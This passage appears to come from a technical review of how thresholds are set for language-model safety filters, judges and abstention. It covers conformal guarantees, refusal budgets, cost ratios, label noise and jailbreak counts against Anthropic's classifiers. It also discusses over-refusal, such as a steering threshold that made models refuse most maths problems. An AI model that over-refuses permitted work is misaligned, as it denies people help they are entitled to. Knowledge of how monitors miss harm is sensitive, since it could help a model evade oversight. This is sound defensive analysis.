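Kotte also tried a monitor with full feedback, meaning that it is told whether each answer was right, even if it withheld that answer. It never broke the limit on the 16 transfers, because it certified no threshold and answered nothing. It was useful on easier tasks, answering 65% of JSON extraction questions without an error under a 10% limit, and 97% of one set of name-finding inputs under a 40% limit.

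According to Kotte, feedback on answered questions alone can't support such a guarantee under arbitrary shift. The proof uses an adversary who makes the first answer wrong, which immediately puts the error rate among answers at 100%. But this adversary would also defeat a monitor with full feedback, because that monitor must also decide whether to answer before it sees the label. In practice, full feedback helps because the monitor can check how a threshold has performed before it answers anything.

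*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) found a similar pattern on 16 streams of medical and mathematics questions, ordered to be difficult. An automatic checker supplied the right answers. The paper's own method is anytime-valid, meaning its bound should hold at every moment, not just on average at the end. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Streams that broke the limit | Streams with no answers | Streams within the limit with some answers |
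|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid method | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 1 |

The anytime-valid method is clearly the best of the four, but it still refused every question on more than half of the streams.

### Labelling one prompt in twenty

A safety team can't label every prompt. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), the monitor passes each prompt to a human with a small fixed probability and receives the true label. It classifies the rest itself and gets no feedback on whether it was right. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that prompt, and the monitor then favours the thresholds with the best estimated performance so far.

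The researchers tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary prompts and adversarial rewrites. A small classifier labeled each prompt as safe or as one of 13 risk categories. They had trained it only on ordinary prompts, so its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on the rewrites. The monitor requested labels for about 5% of prompts. In one setting on the rewrites, it returned about three of the 14 labels on average, and these included the right one for 72% of all prompts, counting prompts sent to a human as failures. Adaptive conformal inference, which was given every label, achieved the same accuracy with somewhat smaller sets.

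The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. If β is the level the operator sets, the expected share of prompts with a correct set is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^{1/3},

where M is the number of candidate thresholds and T is the number of prompts. With 32 thresholds and the 6,404 adversarial prompts, the formula subtracts 25 percentage points, so even β = 100% guarantees only about 75%. Reducing the loss to five points would take about 840,000 prompts.

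A set that contains both "safe" and a category of harm also doesn't determine whether to block the prompt. The guarantee assumes that the attacker fixes the whole sequence of prompts in advance. The attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm but, unlike a real attacker, can't react to what the monitor does.

### When the labels are wrong

Calibration bounds the error rate measured against the labels, so the true error rate can exceed the bound if the labels are wrong. Suppose an operator wants to miss at most 5% of harmful outputs and has a language model label 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are truly harmful. The model labels 800 blatant cases as harmful but 200 subtle ones as safe. A filter calibrated on the 800 misses 40 of them, or 5%. The filter's detector probably gives subtle harm low scores too, so suppose the filter also misses 100 of the 200 mislabelled outputs. It then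 misses 140 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, or 14%, which is well above the 5% limit.

The judge can also mislabel harmless outputs as harmful. If it mislabels 1% of the 9,000 harmless outputs, 90 of them are added to the 800 blatant cases in the calibration set. The filter can let through only about 44 of these 890 outputs. If the 90 resemble other harmless outputs, the filter has to block about half of them, and therefore about half of all harmless traffic.

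Researchers disagree somewhat about how much label errors matter. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that the usual guarantee holds unless the errors follow an adversarial pattern, and that correcting for them is mostly unnecessary. Random errors would have been harmless in the first example above, because the filter would have missed about 5% of the 200 mislabelled outputs too. But *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that errors can push the true rate above or below the nominal one, depending on how they relate to the scores. One bad case is when the judge and the detector overlook the same subtle harm, which is probably common because both are often language models trained on similar data.

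Online methods are also vulnerable to wrong labels. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a correction that requires a known error rate and errors that are uniform across labels. A judge that mostly fails on subtle harm doesn't meet the second condition.

A more practical remedy is to measure the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine many verdicts from a judge with a small set of human labels. If the judge flags a share a of harmful outputs and a share b of harmless ones, and the true harmful share is r, the judge will report

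b + (a − b)r.

If 5% of outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 80% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones, it flags 5.9% of all outputs. The operator can estimate the judge's two flagging rates from the human labels, but has to allow for error in those estimates. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 human labels, 50 on harmful outputs and 150 on harmless ones, the paper's formula lets the operator certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence only if the judge flags fewer than 4.0% of outputs, which corresponds to a true harmful rate of about 2.6%. Most of this margin comes from having only 150 human labels on harmless outputs, so another 90,000 verdicts would hardly help.

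The human labels must also come from the same kind of outputs as the judge's verdicts. If people label unfiltered outputs but the judge checks only outputs that passed the filter, the remaining harm will be subtler and the judge will detect less of it than estimated.

### A baseline for detecting drift

The bound is worth calculating even though it can fail in many ways, because a stated error rate can expose mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a filter calibrated on 999 harmless prompts should refuse about 5% of new harmless prompts, but it refuses 9% of 1,000. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the operator should look for a changed model, a different mix of users or a calibration mistake.

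One such mistake is using the same data to choose the best of many configurations and to set its threshold. In a simulation by Dubey and Huo with a 10% target, choosing among 100 configurations this way raised the average error to 15.9%. Setting the threshold on fresh data brought it back to 9.9%.

Dubey and Huo also turn the bound into an alarm. They first compute an upper limit b on the system's error rate that holds with high probability. An imaginary gambler then starts with one unit of money and bets that errors are more frequent than b. After each labelled answer, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

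1 + λ(e − b),

where e is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake. With b = 17.5% and λ = 1, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.825 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.825. If the true error rate is at most b, the expected wealth never grows, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 2.5%. The operator can check after every answer without weakening this guarantee. Seven errors in a row would be enough to set off the alarm.

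In the multiple-choice tests, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where a separate audit found that the shift pushed errors above b. It did not go off in any of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or none. The runs reused small pools of questions, so they amount to far fewer than 432 independent tests. Small changes take a long time to detect. In simulations with an excess of four percentage points, the median delay was about 3,000 answers.

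An online method running alone can hide the same shift. When the traffic turned to philosophy, its error rate rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, while the fixed threshold's error rate nearly quadrupled. An operator can run both on the same scores, using the online threshold to choose the answers and the fixed one to detect the change. This check still depends on correct labels, so it would miss any harm that the judge can't recognise.

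## How do practitioners choose a threshold when the guaranteed one is of no use?

A detector can be worth deploying and still have no useful threshold at a strict level. With the two-normal detector at d = 2, for example, holding either error rate to 1% pushes the other to 63%. An operator who has to ship a filter anyway can raise α until the filter is useful, which keeps a formal but weak bound, or choose the threshold by a different rule and accept whatever error rates it produces, with no bound.

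With this detector, a score threshold of 1.0 refuses 16% of harmless prompts and catches 84% of harmful ones. One operator might choose this threshold by calibrating at α = 16%, and another by maximising accuracy on a benchmark. Their filters would behave identically, but only the first operator could guarantee anything about new traffic.

### Raising the level

Researchers often use loose levels. Value-filtered decoding needed an α of 0.25 to 0.45 before it clearly improved safety, and Kotte suggested error limits of 30% or 40% for hard tasks.

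*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how a filter performs as its risk level, α, is loosened. The filter releases an answer only if the answer's score passes a threshold. When a judge model supplied the score and conformal risk control set the threshold, released answers had 98.9% less factual error than withheld ones at α = 1%, 65.3% less at 10% and 46.5% less at 20%. With a score based on agreement among several answers, the reduction was still 86.0% at 20%. Fixed cutoffs between 0.80 and 0.99 on the judge's score gave reductions of only 9% to 13%. These figures don't settle which rule is most useful, because a filter can do well on this comparison by releasing very few answers. They do suggest that a judge's score of 0.95 shouldn't be read as a 95% chance of being right.

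A loose bound is worth having only if the filter catches more harm than refusing prompts at random would. At a 16% level, random refusal would catch 16% of harm. If an operator tries several levels and keeps the one with the best results, the bound needs a correction for that choice.

### A fixed refusal budget

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe four versions. They set the thresholds of the first two so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats, and used the same rate for the second stage of the third. Then they measured refusals on Anthropic's own traffic and paid people to attack the filters. They counted a jailbreak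 as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Production queries refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

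The arithmetic of such a budget is almost the same as in split conformal calibration. With 100,000 harmless calibration prompts and a 0.1% level, the conformal rule allows 99 refusals and the plain budget allows 100. But WildChat's users aren't Claude's users, so the refusal rate may be different in production. The first two versions had the same budget, yet one refused nearly twice as much production traffic as the other, though they guarded different models, which may explain part of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues present their rates as measurements and claim no formal bound.

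The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on December 1, 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it includes every refused query, even any that deserved refusal. The actual rate for harmless queries therefore can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

The same post describes an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement. Measured from the 0.073% in the newer paper's table, the drop is about a third.

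A refusal budget doesn't limit misses, so the evidence about them comes from attacks on the system. One high-risk jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours is a low rate, but attackers would have found one or none about half the time even if the final system were exactly as vulnerable per query as the two-stage cascade. Experts working outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks that worked on the cascade across many questions, exposing weaknesses that the programme hadn't revealed.

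A cascade lets the operator use a different rule at each stage. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, the only one that could refuse. In the final system, the first stage passed on 5.5% of traffic, and more than 99% of those exchanges still got an answer. But both stages have to flag a harmful exchange to stop it, so the strict budget at the second stage determines much of the miss rate. According to the paper, OpenAI also uses two tiers, and the first checks only the topic.

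### Putting a price on each error

A refusal budget doesn't say why 0.1% is the right number. An operator can answer that by putting a cost on each error. Let C_r be the cost of refusing a harmless prompt and C_m the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking a prompt x has an expected cost of P(harmless | x) · C_r, and letting it through has an expected cost of P(harmful | x) · C_m. Blocking is cheaper when the second number is larger. By Bayes' rule, this happens when

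L(x) > (1 − π) · C_r / (π · C_m),

where L is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma and π is the harmful share of traffic. The best filter has the same form as before, but costs and prevalence now set the cutoff.

In the two-normal model, a cutoff of k on the likelihood ratio corresponds to a score threshold of d/2 + ln(k)/d. The table uses d = 2 and π = 0.1%. Its last column compares the total loss from errors with the loss from blocking nothing or blocking everything, whichever is smaller.

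| Cost of a miss, in refusals | Score threshold | Harmless prompts refused | Harm caught | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 68% |
| 10,000 | −0.15 | 56% | 98% | 28% |

In the top row, the best filter refuses almost nothing, because a miss isn't bad enough to justify many refusals. At a ratio of 1,000, the best filter's errors on a million messages are as bad as 317,000 wrongful refusals. Either of the 1% bounds would roughly double that harm, one through refusals and the other through misses.

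The right threshold depends on the prevalence of harm as much as on how bad each kind of error is. If harm is really 0.01% of traffic, an operator who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal should use the row for 100. Few operators know the prevalence of serious harm to within a factor of ten.

The formula also requires an accurate likelihood ratio. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the filter should block any prompt with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and hardly any detector estimates probabilities that small reliably. A more practical method is to add up the costs at each possible threshold on labelled data, reweighted to match real prevalence, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This requires only a score that ranks prompts well and enough harmful examples.

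For abstention, Kotte recommends limiting selective risk, the average error rate over the questions answered, to the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. That ratio is the right cutoff for a single answer but too loose a limit for an average. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 10%. Suppose the chance of error is spread evenly between 0% and 50% across questions. Answering only those below 10% gives an average error rate of 5%. If the operator aims for an average of 10% instead, the model will answer questions with up to a 20% chance of error, where the expected loss from answering is up to twice the loss from abstaining.

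### The costs hidden in accuracy and F1

Many teams never discuss costs and simply take the threshold with the best accuracy or F1 score on validation data. This implies a cost ratio too, and the ratio depends on how many harmful examples the validation set happens to contain. Here are the thresholds that each rule would choose for the d = 2 detector:

| Validation data | Rule | Harmless prompts refused | Harm caught |
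|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful | Best accuracy | 16% | 84% |
| Half harmful | Best F1 | 20% | 88% |
| 0.1% harmful | Best accuracy | 0.0004% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% harmful | Best F1 | 0.09% | 13% |

A team that maximises accuracy on a balanced benchmark and then deploys on traffic with 0.1% harm has, in effect, decided that missing a harmful prompt is about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Maximising accuracy on realistic data would instead switch the filter off. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares commercial filters mainly by a weighted F1 score, which gives more weight to whichever class has more examples, so its ranking could change with the mix of prompts.

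A threshold tuned on one kind of data can also fail on another. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tested CAST, a method that switches on refusals when a model's internal activations pass a threshold. A grid search had picked the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless examples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 74.6% right without CAST and 0.4% with it. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. A search that included maths problems might have avoided these drops. Kwon and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method.

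Some researchers set limits on both kinds of error. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, make models refuse more by adding a "refusal direction" to their activations. They choose the smallest strength that makes the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusals below a chosen limit. There may be no setting that meets both requirements, but the operator would find that out before deployment. For example, the d = 2 detector has to refuse 24% of harmless prompts to catch 90% of harmful ones, so it can't meet a 5% limit on over-refusals.

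### Zero, severity levels and judges' instructions

ALTSTEER avoids tuning by using a boundary that comes with the score. For each prompt, the method measures how closely the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusing. The measure is a cosine, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged over all the model's layers. If it is positive, the method steers the response towards a refusal with a safe alternative. Kwon and colleagues also tried other thresholds. Their precision and recall figures for Qwen2.5-7B imply these rates:

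| Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 97% | 90% |
| 0 | 81% | 0.6% |
| +0.1 | 59% | under 0.1% |
| +0.2 | 1% | 0% |

A threshold of zero works well here, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. When the researchers used a single layer of the same model instead of the average, a threshold of zero flagged every prompt. They acknowledge that zero isn't universally optimal. The harmless prompts also seem to have been mostly maths problems, which are easy to tell from requests for malware. More reassuringly, on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, the share Qwen answered fell only from 96.8% to 95.2%.

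A probability of 0.5, another natural-looking cutoff, is right only if the probabilities are accurate and a miss is no worse than a wrongful refusal.

Customers who use a vendor's filter may have even less choice. Kuamr and colleagues describe OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as systems that compare a risk score with a preset threshold. Suppose a vendor reports severity as safe, low, medium or high, and a customer's harmless messages fall into those levels 97%, 2.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of the time. By refusing everything rated at least low, medium or high, the customer can refuse 3%, 0.5% or 0.1% of harmless messages, but nothing in between. The levels describe how bad the text looks, so the customer can learn the error rate at each threshold only by measuring it on their own traffic.

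If a judge model returns only a verdict, the wording of its instructions takes the place of a threshold. Kuamr and colleagues compare a simple instruction, a detailed one with categories of harm, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. In Jawad and colleagues' tests, better wording caught many more attacks while blocking few extra harmless inputs. But wording is harder to adjust precisely than a threshold. If an operator wants slightly fewer refusals, a small edit to the prompt may change almost nothing or a great deal.

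### What reviewers can handle

When people review the messages a filter flags, practitioners often set the threshold by how many messages the reviewers have time to check. If a team can review 500 of a million messages a day, the simplest rule is to send it the 500 with the highest scores. With the d = 2 detector and 1,000 harmful messages a day, about 90 of those 500 would be harmful, and the other 910 or so harmful messages would get through.

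This rule works poorly during an attack. Suppose the number of harmful messages rises to 10,000 while total traffic stays the same. About 410 of the 500 reviewed messages are now harmful, so the filter looks far more precise to its users. Yet the share of harmful messages it catches has fallen from 9% to 4%, because there are more of them and the team still reviews only 500 messages. A fixed threshold would have kept catching 9%, but it would have sent the team about 1,300 messages.

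### Who sets the costs?

A refusal mostly affects the user, while a miss may harm someone who has never used the product. The operator, who chooses the threshold, is affected by both indirectly, through complaints, lost customers and bad publicity. Any threshold implies how many times worse a miss is than a refusal, and calculating that number would at least let outsiders dispute the operator's choice. For the d = 2 detector and 0.1% harm, a 1% refusal budget implies that a miss is about 70 times as bad as a refusal.

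How harmful a refusal seems depends on what it is compared with, as Anthropic's 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 shows. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it deliberately launched the model with a very broad biology classifier, because the alternative was to hold the model back until the safeguards were more precise. A few extra refusals seem a small loss compared with having no access to the model.

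Anthropic also reduced the harm done by each wrongful block. According to its support page, automated checks run on every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and many flagged requests get an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. Under the cost formula, this justifies a stricter filter. If a weaker answer does a tenth of the damage of a refusal, a cost ratio of 100 becomes 1,000, and the d = 2 filter should intervene on 16% of harmless prompts instead of 1.6%.

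The damage is still large for some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the classifiers kept sending their prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. The share rerouted varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench. These testers would barely affect an average over ordinary traffic.

Users may also care whether they can see when a safeguard acts, which error rates don't measure. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic first used safeguards that users couldn't see. In a statement that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company says it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. It calls this "the wrong tradeoff" and promises to show users every time a request falls back to a weaker model. Visible safeguards are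 easier for attackers to probe, so Anthropic was accepting more risk, or more false positives, to be open with users.

Governments can also change how much a miss costs a developer. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that the model came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure applies only to that one technique. A miss that can take a product off the market is very expensive for its maker, whatever harm it does to anyone else.

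### What the operator loses

Kotte's experiments give some idea of how often informal thresholds fail. He tuned thresholds for three confidence scores on calibration data, without a confidence bound, and tested them on five models and eight datasets with a 10% limit on selective risk. The risk exceeded that limit in three of the 40 settings (7.5%) for each of two scores, and in five (12.5%) for the third.

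With these thresholds, the models abstained on average on about 85% of questions or more, and only about 2% of the answers they gave were wrong. A perfect score would have required an average abstention rate of only 38% across the eight datasets. Under the informal rules, the models therefore withheld far more answers than a perfect score would have required, and still broke the limit in a few settings. An operator with a single deployment couldn't have known whether theirs was one of those settings.

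The comparison with certified thresholds is less one-sided than it looks, because Kotte's certificates also allowed a failure rate of up to 10%. His table gives the certified method an average abstention rate of only 7.5%, but that average covers only the settings it could certify, which were mostly easy.

Operators also get a biased estimate of the filter's performance if they measure it on the data they used for tuning. Suppose a team lowers its threshold until the filter catches all 50 harmful examples in its test set. The team can report a miss rate of 0%, but the expected miss rate on new examples from the same source is 1/51, or about 2%, and one team in 20 would have a true rate above 5.8%.

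Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rates avoid this problem because they set the thresholds on WildChat and measured refusals on production traffic. But the problem does affect some of their detection results, because when they combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the same test set they used to report results. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the bias there is probably small.

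## Can a threshold be chosen for usefulness and still carry a guarantee?

An operator who picked a threshold by cost, accuracy or a refusal budget can still get a guarantee for it by freezing the filter and testing it on prompts that played no part in the choice. If the filter misses five of 500 harmful test prompts, the Clopper–Pearson bound puts its true miss rate at no more than about 2.1%, with 95% confidence. If it also refuses 50 of 5,000 harmless test prompts, the same bound puts its false refusal rate at no more than 1.3%. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the operator computes each at 97.5%, which raises the miss limit to 2.3% and barely changes the refusal limit.

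The test requires no target level, so it always returns an answer. With the d = 2 detector and a threshold of 1.0, a typical test would show 80 misses among 500 harmful prompts and give a limit of about 19% on the miss rate. That limit is valid, although the filter is mediocre. The operator can choose any point on the trade-off between misses and false refusals, but this choice doesn't improve the trade-off. Improving it would mean missing less harm at the same false refusal rate, or giving more useful answers at the same error rate.

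### Why the test data must be new

Suppose 20 filters each miss 3% of harmful prompts, and their mistakes are independent. An operator tests them all on the same 500 harmful prompts and keeps the one with the fewest misses. A single filter gets a 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate below 3% only if it misses eight prompts or fewer, which happens 3.5% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 51%, so the chosen filter's limit is below its true miss rate about half the time. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias, in which choosing the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe favours risk estimates that are too low.

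An operator who expects to need several attempts can plan for them by using a higher confidence level for each. With five attempts on the same prompts, each at 99% confidence, five misses in 500 give a limit of about 2.6% instead of 2.1%.

A bound that holds at every threshold at once allows unlimited attempts. One option, which Rava and Gang mention, is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate at every threshold is at most the observed rate plus

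√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For 500 harmful prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. The operator can study the whole curve and pick any threshold, but the upper limit on the miss rate at the threshold with five misses is now 6.5%. Cutting the margin to one point takes about 15,000 harmful prompts. The margin is the same at every threshold, so it is especially loose where the miss rate is low.

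### Choosing the level afterwards

Operators may also want to choose the level α after seeing the data. Standard conformal prediction doesn't allow this, but a version based on e-values does, according to *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025). An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. For a filter that limits false refusals, the null hypothesis is that the new prompt is harmless. One possible e-value is the new prompt's score divided by the average of that score and the n harmless calibration scores. If the new prompt is harmless, exchangeability makes the expected value of this ratio exactly 1. The filter refuses the prompt if its e-value is at least 1/α.

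*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves in one line that α can depend on the data. A false refusal at level α requires an e-value of at least 1/α, so a quantity that equals 1/α when a false refusal occurs and 0 otherwise never exceeds the e-value. Since the e-value averages at most 1, so does this quantity, however the operator picked α. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the measures of evidence that allow this are exactly the inverses of e-values.

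The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the overall error rate can exceed the average level chosen. Suppose an operator chooses an error level of 5% half the time and 20% the other half. The guarantee still holds if the error rate is zero at the 5% level and 40% at the 20% level, because 0.5 × 0.40/0.20 = 1. The overall error rate is then 20%, although the average level is 12.5%.

In *Backward Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) use e-values to put usefulness first. The user fixes how many options an answer set may contain, and the method finds the strictest error level that gives a set that small. It then estimates the average level by treating each calibration example in turn as the new one. The guarantee is that the error rate is approximately no higher than the average level, and the approximation works well when the level varies little. In their tests on images,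 with sets of one to three options out of ten, the error rate stayed below the average level. They also point out that if the set size never changes, the user can count how often sets of that size contain the right answer, which is the test on held-out data again and needs no e-values.

This freedom can make the filter inert. If a detector's scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.1 on harmless prompts, no prompt can have an e-value above about 10, so the filter would refuse nothing at any level below 10%. A different e-value might do better, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality behind the method can make it conservative. Even a perfect version would only help the operator choose a point on the existing trade-off.

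### Sending unclear cases elsewhere

Rava and Gang bound both error rates by using two thresholds and leaving the cases between them undecided. A filter built this way would allow prompts that score below the lower threshold, block those above the upper one, and send the rest to a person or another system. Of the prompts it decides on, it would let through at most a share α₁ of the harmful ones and block at most a share α₂ of the harmless ones. Both limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

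1. Take every pair of thresholds that the calibration scores allow.
2. For each pair, count the right and wrong decisions among harmful and harmless examples separately.
3. Keep the pairs whose counts are strong enough evidence that both error rates are below their limits.
4. Deploy the highest lower threshold and the smallest upper threshold found among these pairs. If they cross, use the upper one for both.

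The proof relates all the pairs to one martingale per class, like the one used for value-filtered decoding, and gives the exact probability that the martingale ever crosses the required level. The search therefore doesn't need to divide δ among the pairs.

Their simulations use the same two normal distributions as the d = 2 detector. With both limits at 10%, δ = 0.05 and 500 calibration examples per class, the certified method left 42.2% of cases undecided, compared with 19.4% if the distributions were known perfectly. At d = 3, the certified method left 1.7% undecided. Choosing thresholds by their observed error rates left fewer cases undecided, but broke at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs. The certified method did so in at most 0.5% of runs.

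Stricter limits quickly make the undecided group too large. With both limits at 1%, a d = 2 detector must leave more than 80% of cases undecided, even with perfect knowledge. For an operator with a million messages a day, that is more than 800,000 undecided messages, too many for people to read.

Whether the method improves the trade-off depends on what happens to the undecided prompts. With perfect knowledge and 10% limits, the filter wrongly allows 8% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 8% of harmless ones. If a perfect reviewer handles the 19% left undecided, both error rates stay at 8%, half of what the detector could achieve alone with its two error rates set equal. But if the operator refuses the undecided prompts, the result is an ordinary filter with a lower threshold, which allows 8% of harmful prompts and blocks 27% of harmless ones.

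### Guaranteeing how often the model answers

For question answering, an operator can start by choosing the share of questions the model should answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, apply the usual conformal rule to the model's uncertainty scores. With 999 calibration questions, an operator who wants the model to answer at least half of new questions would set the threshold at the 500th smallest score. If no scores are tied, the chance of answering a new question is then between 50% and 50.1%. This participation guarantee needs no labels, because it doesn't depend on which answers are right.

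A model that answered a random half of the questions would satisfy it too, so Xu and colleagues add a bound on the share of given answers that are correct:

(share of correct answers kept) × (share of all answers correct) / (participation rate + 1/(n + 1)).

Suppose 600 of the 999 answers are correct and 420 of those are among the 500 that pass the threshold. The formula gives 83.8%, just below the observed 84%. This leaves almost no margin for sampling error, because the proof treats proportions measured on the calibration set as the true ones. The 83.8% is therefore a good estimate but not a strict finite-sample guarantee. If 420 of 500 answers to fresh questions were correct, the Clopper–Pearson bound would guarantee only about 81%.

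The operator gives up control of the error rate. If the model is inaccurate, it still answers half of the questions and gets many of them wrong. In the paper's tests on six datasets, an average of 25% of the answers given were wrong.

The participation rule only selects a point on the trade-off, but the paper's new uncertainty score may improve the trade-off itself. The score measures how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of the text. With Gemma-3-4B on TruthfulQA, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.60 for perplexity and 0.70 for the best of the other scores. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because it was trained on labelled answers and the other scores weren't.

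### Moving between a helpful model and a cautious one

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) routes each case between a Primary model, which is cheaper or more helpful, and a Guardian, which is more accurate or cautious. The Primary scores every option, and those within λ of the top score become candidates. If there is only one candidate, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian picks from the candidates. A larger λ leaves more candidates, so the Guardian decides more often. The loss is the Guardian's highest score for any option minus its highest score for a candidate, and conformal risk control finds the smallest λ that keeps the average loss within α.

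Overman and Bayati ran their safety test on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each prompt had two replies, and annotators had marked the more helpful one as less safe. GPT-4.1 was the Primary and scored only helpfulness. The limit applied to extra severity, which is how much worse the chosen reply was than the safer one on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column compares the method with random routing that produces the same average severity.

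| Limit on extra severity | Extra severity observed | More helpful reply chosen | Guardian used | Gain over random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.68 | 51.9% | 0% | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 44.3% | 36% | 2.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 32.5% | 72% | 3.7 points |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 21.4% | 92% | 1.5 points |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% | – |

The method met every limit, but it never beat random routing by more than 3.7 points. Most of the operator's safety gain comes from using the Guardian more often, with a similar loss of helpfulness. The Primary was also a weak judge of which of two replies was more helpful, agreeing with the annotators 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

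The Guardian used the dataset's own severity labels, which a deployed system would not have. A person or a judge model would have to rate the replies instead, and the guarantee would cover only those ratings.

On TruthfulQA, the aim was to save money while losing at most a share α of the Guardian's accuracy. GPT-4.1 nano got 55.9% of questions right for $0.03 per thousand, and GPT-4.1 got 83.3% right for $0.62. At α = 10%, the combined system got 76.6% right for $0.41, beating random routing at the same cost by 3.1 points. At α = 25%, it did 1.1 points worse than random routing.

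Overman and Bayati prove that, under some smoothness conditions, no other threshold on the same score gap that stays within the limit would be noticeably more useful. So calibration finds a point close to the best one on the curve, but getting a better curve requires changing the system. Letting the Guardian choose from all the options, not only the Primary's candidates, raised accuracy at α = 25% from 62.1% to 68.7% and cost about 10% more. Replacing the nano model with GPT-4.1 mini helped more, and at α = 2.5% the new pair matched the Guardian's accuracy at 61% of its cost.

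Prinster and colleagues mix two models in a different way. They start with a safe model with a known, acceptable risk, and limit how much more likely a new model may make any response than the safe model does. If the safe model gives a response a probability of 2% and the new one gives it 10%, a cap of three times the safe model's probability cuts the 10% to 6%, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. They use the safe model's past outputs to calibrate the cap, choosing the loosest one that keeps the estimated risk within the limit. They tested the method on data selection and synthetic sequence design, not chat, so its effect on a chatbot's helpfulness is unknown.

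### Training the score and varying the promise

Claim deletion often removes most of a reply. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) offers two remedies and tests both on medical questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

One remedy is to train the confidence score so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. The method combines four existing scores and adjusts their weights. During training, it repeatedly splits the data, calibrates a threshold on one part and counts the surviving claims on the other. It also calculates how a small change in the weights would move the threshold, so that training accounts for calibration. A final calibration on separate data preserves the guarantee. At the same 90% target, the filter kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the score based on agreement among alternative replies.

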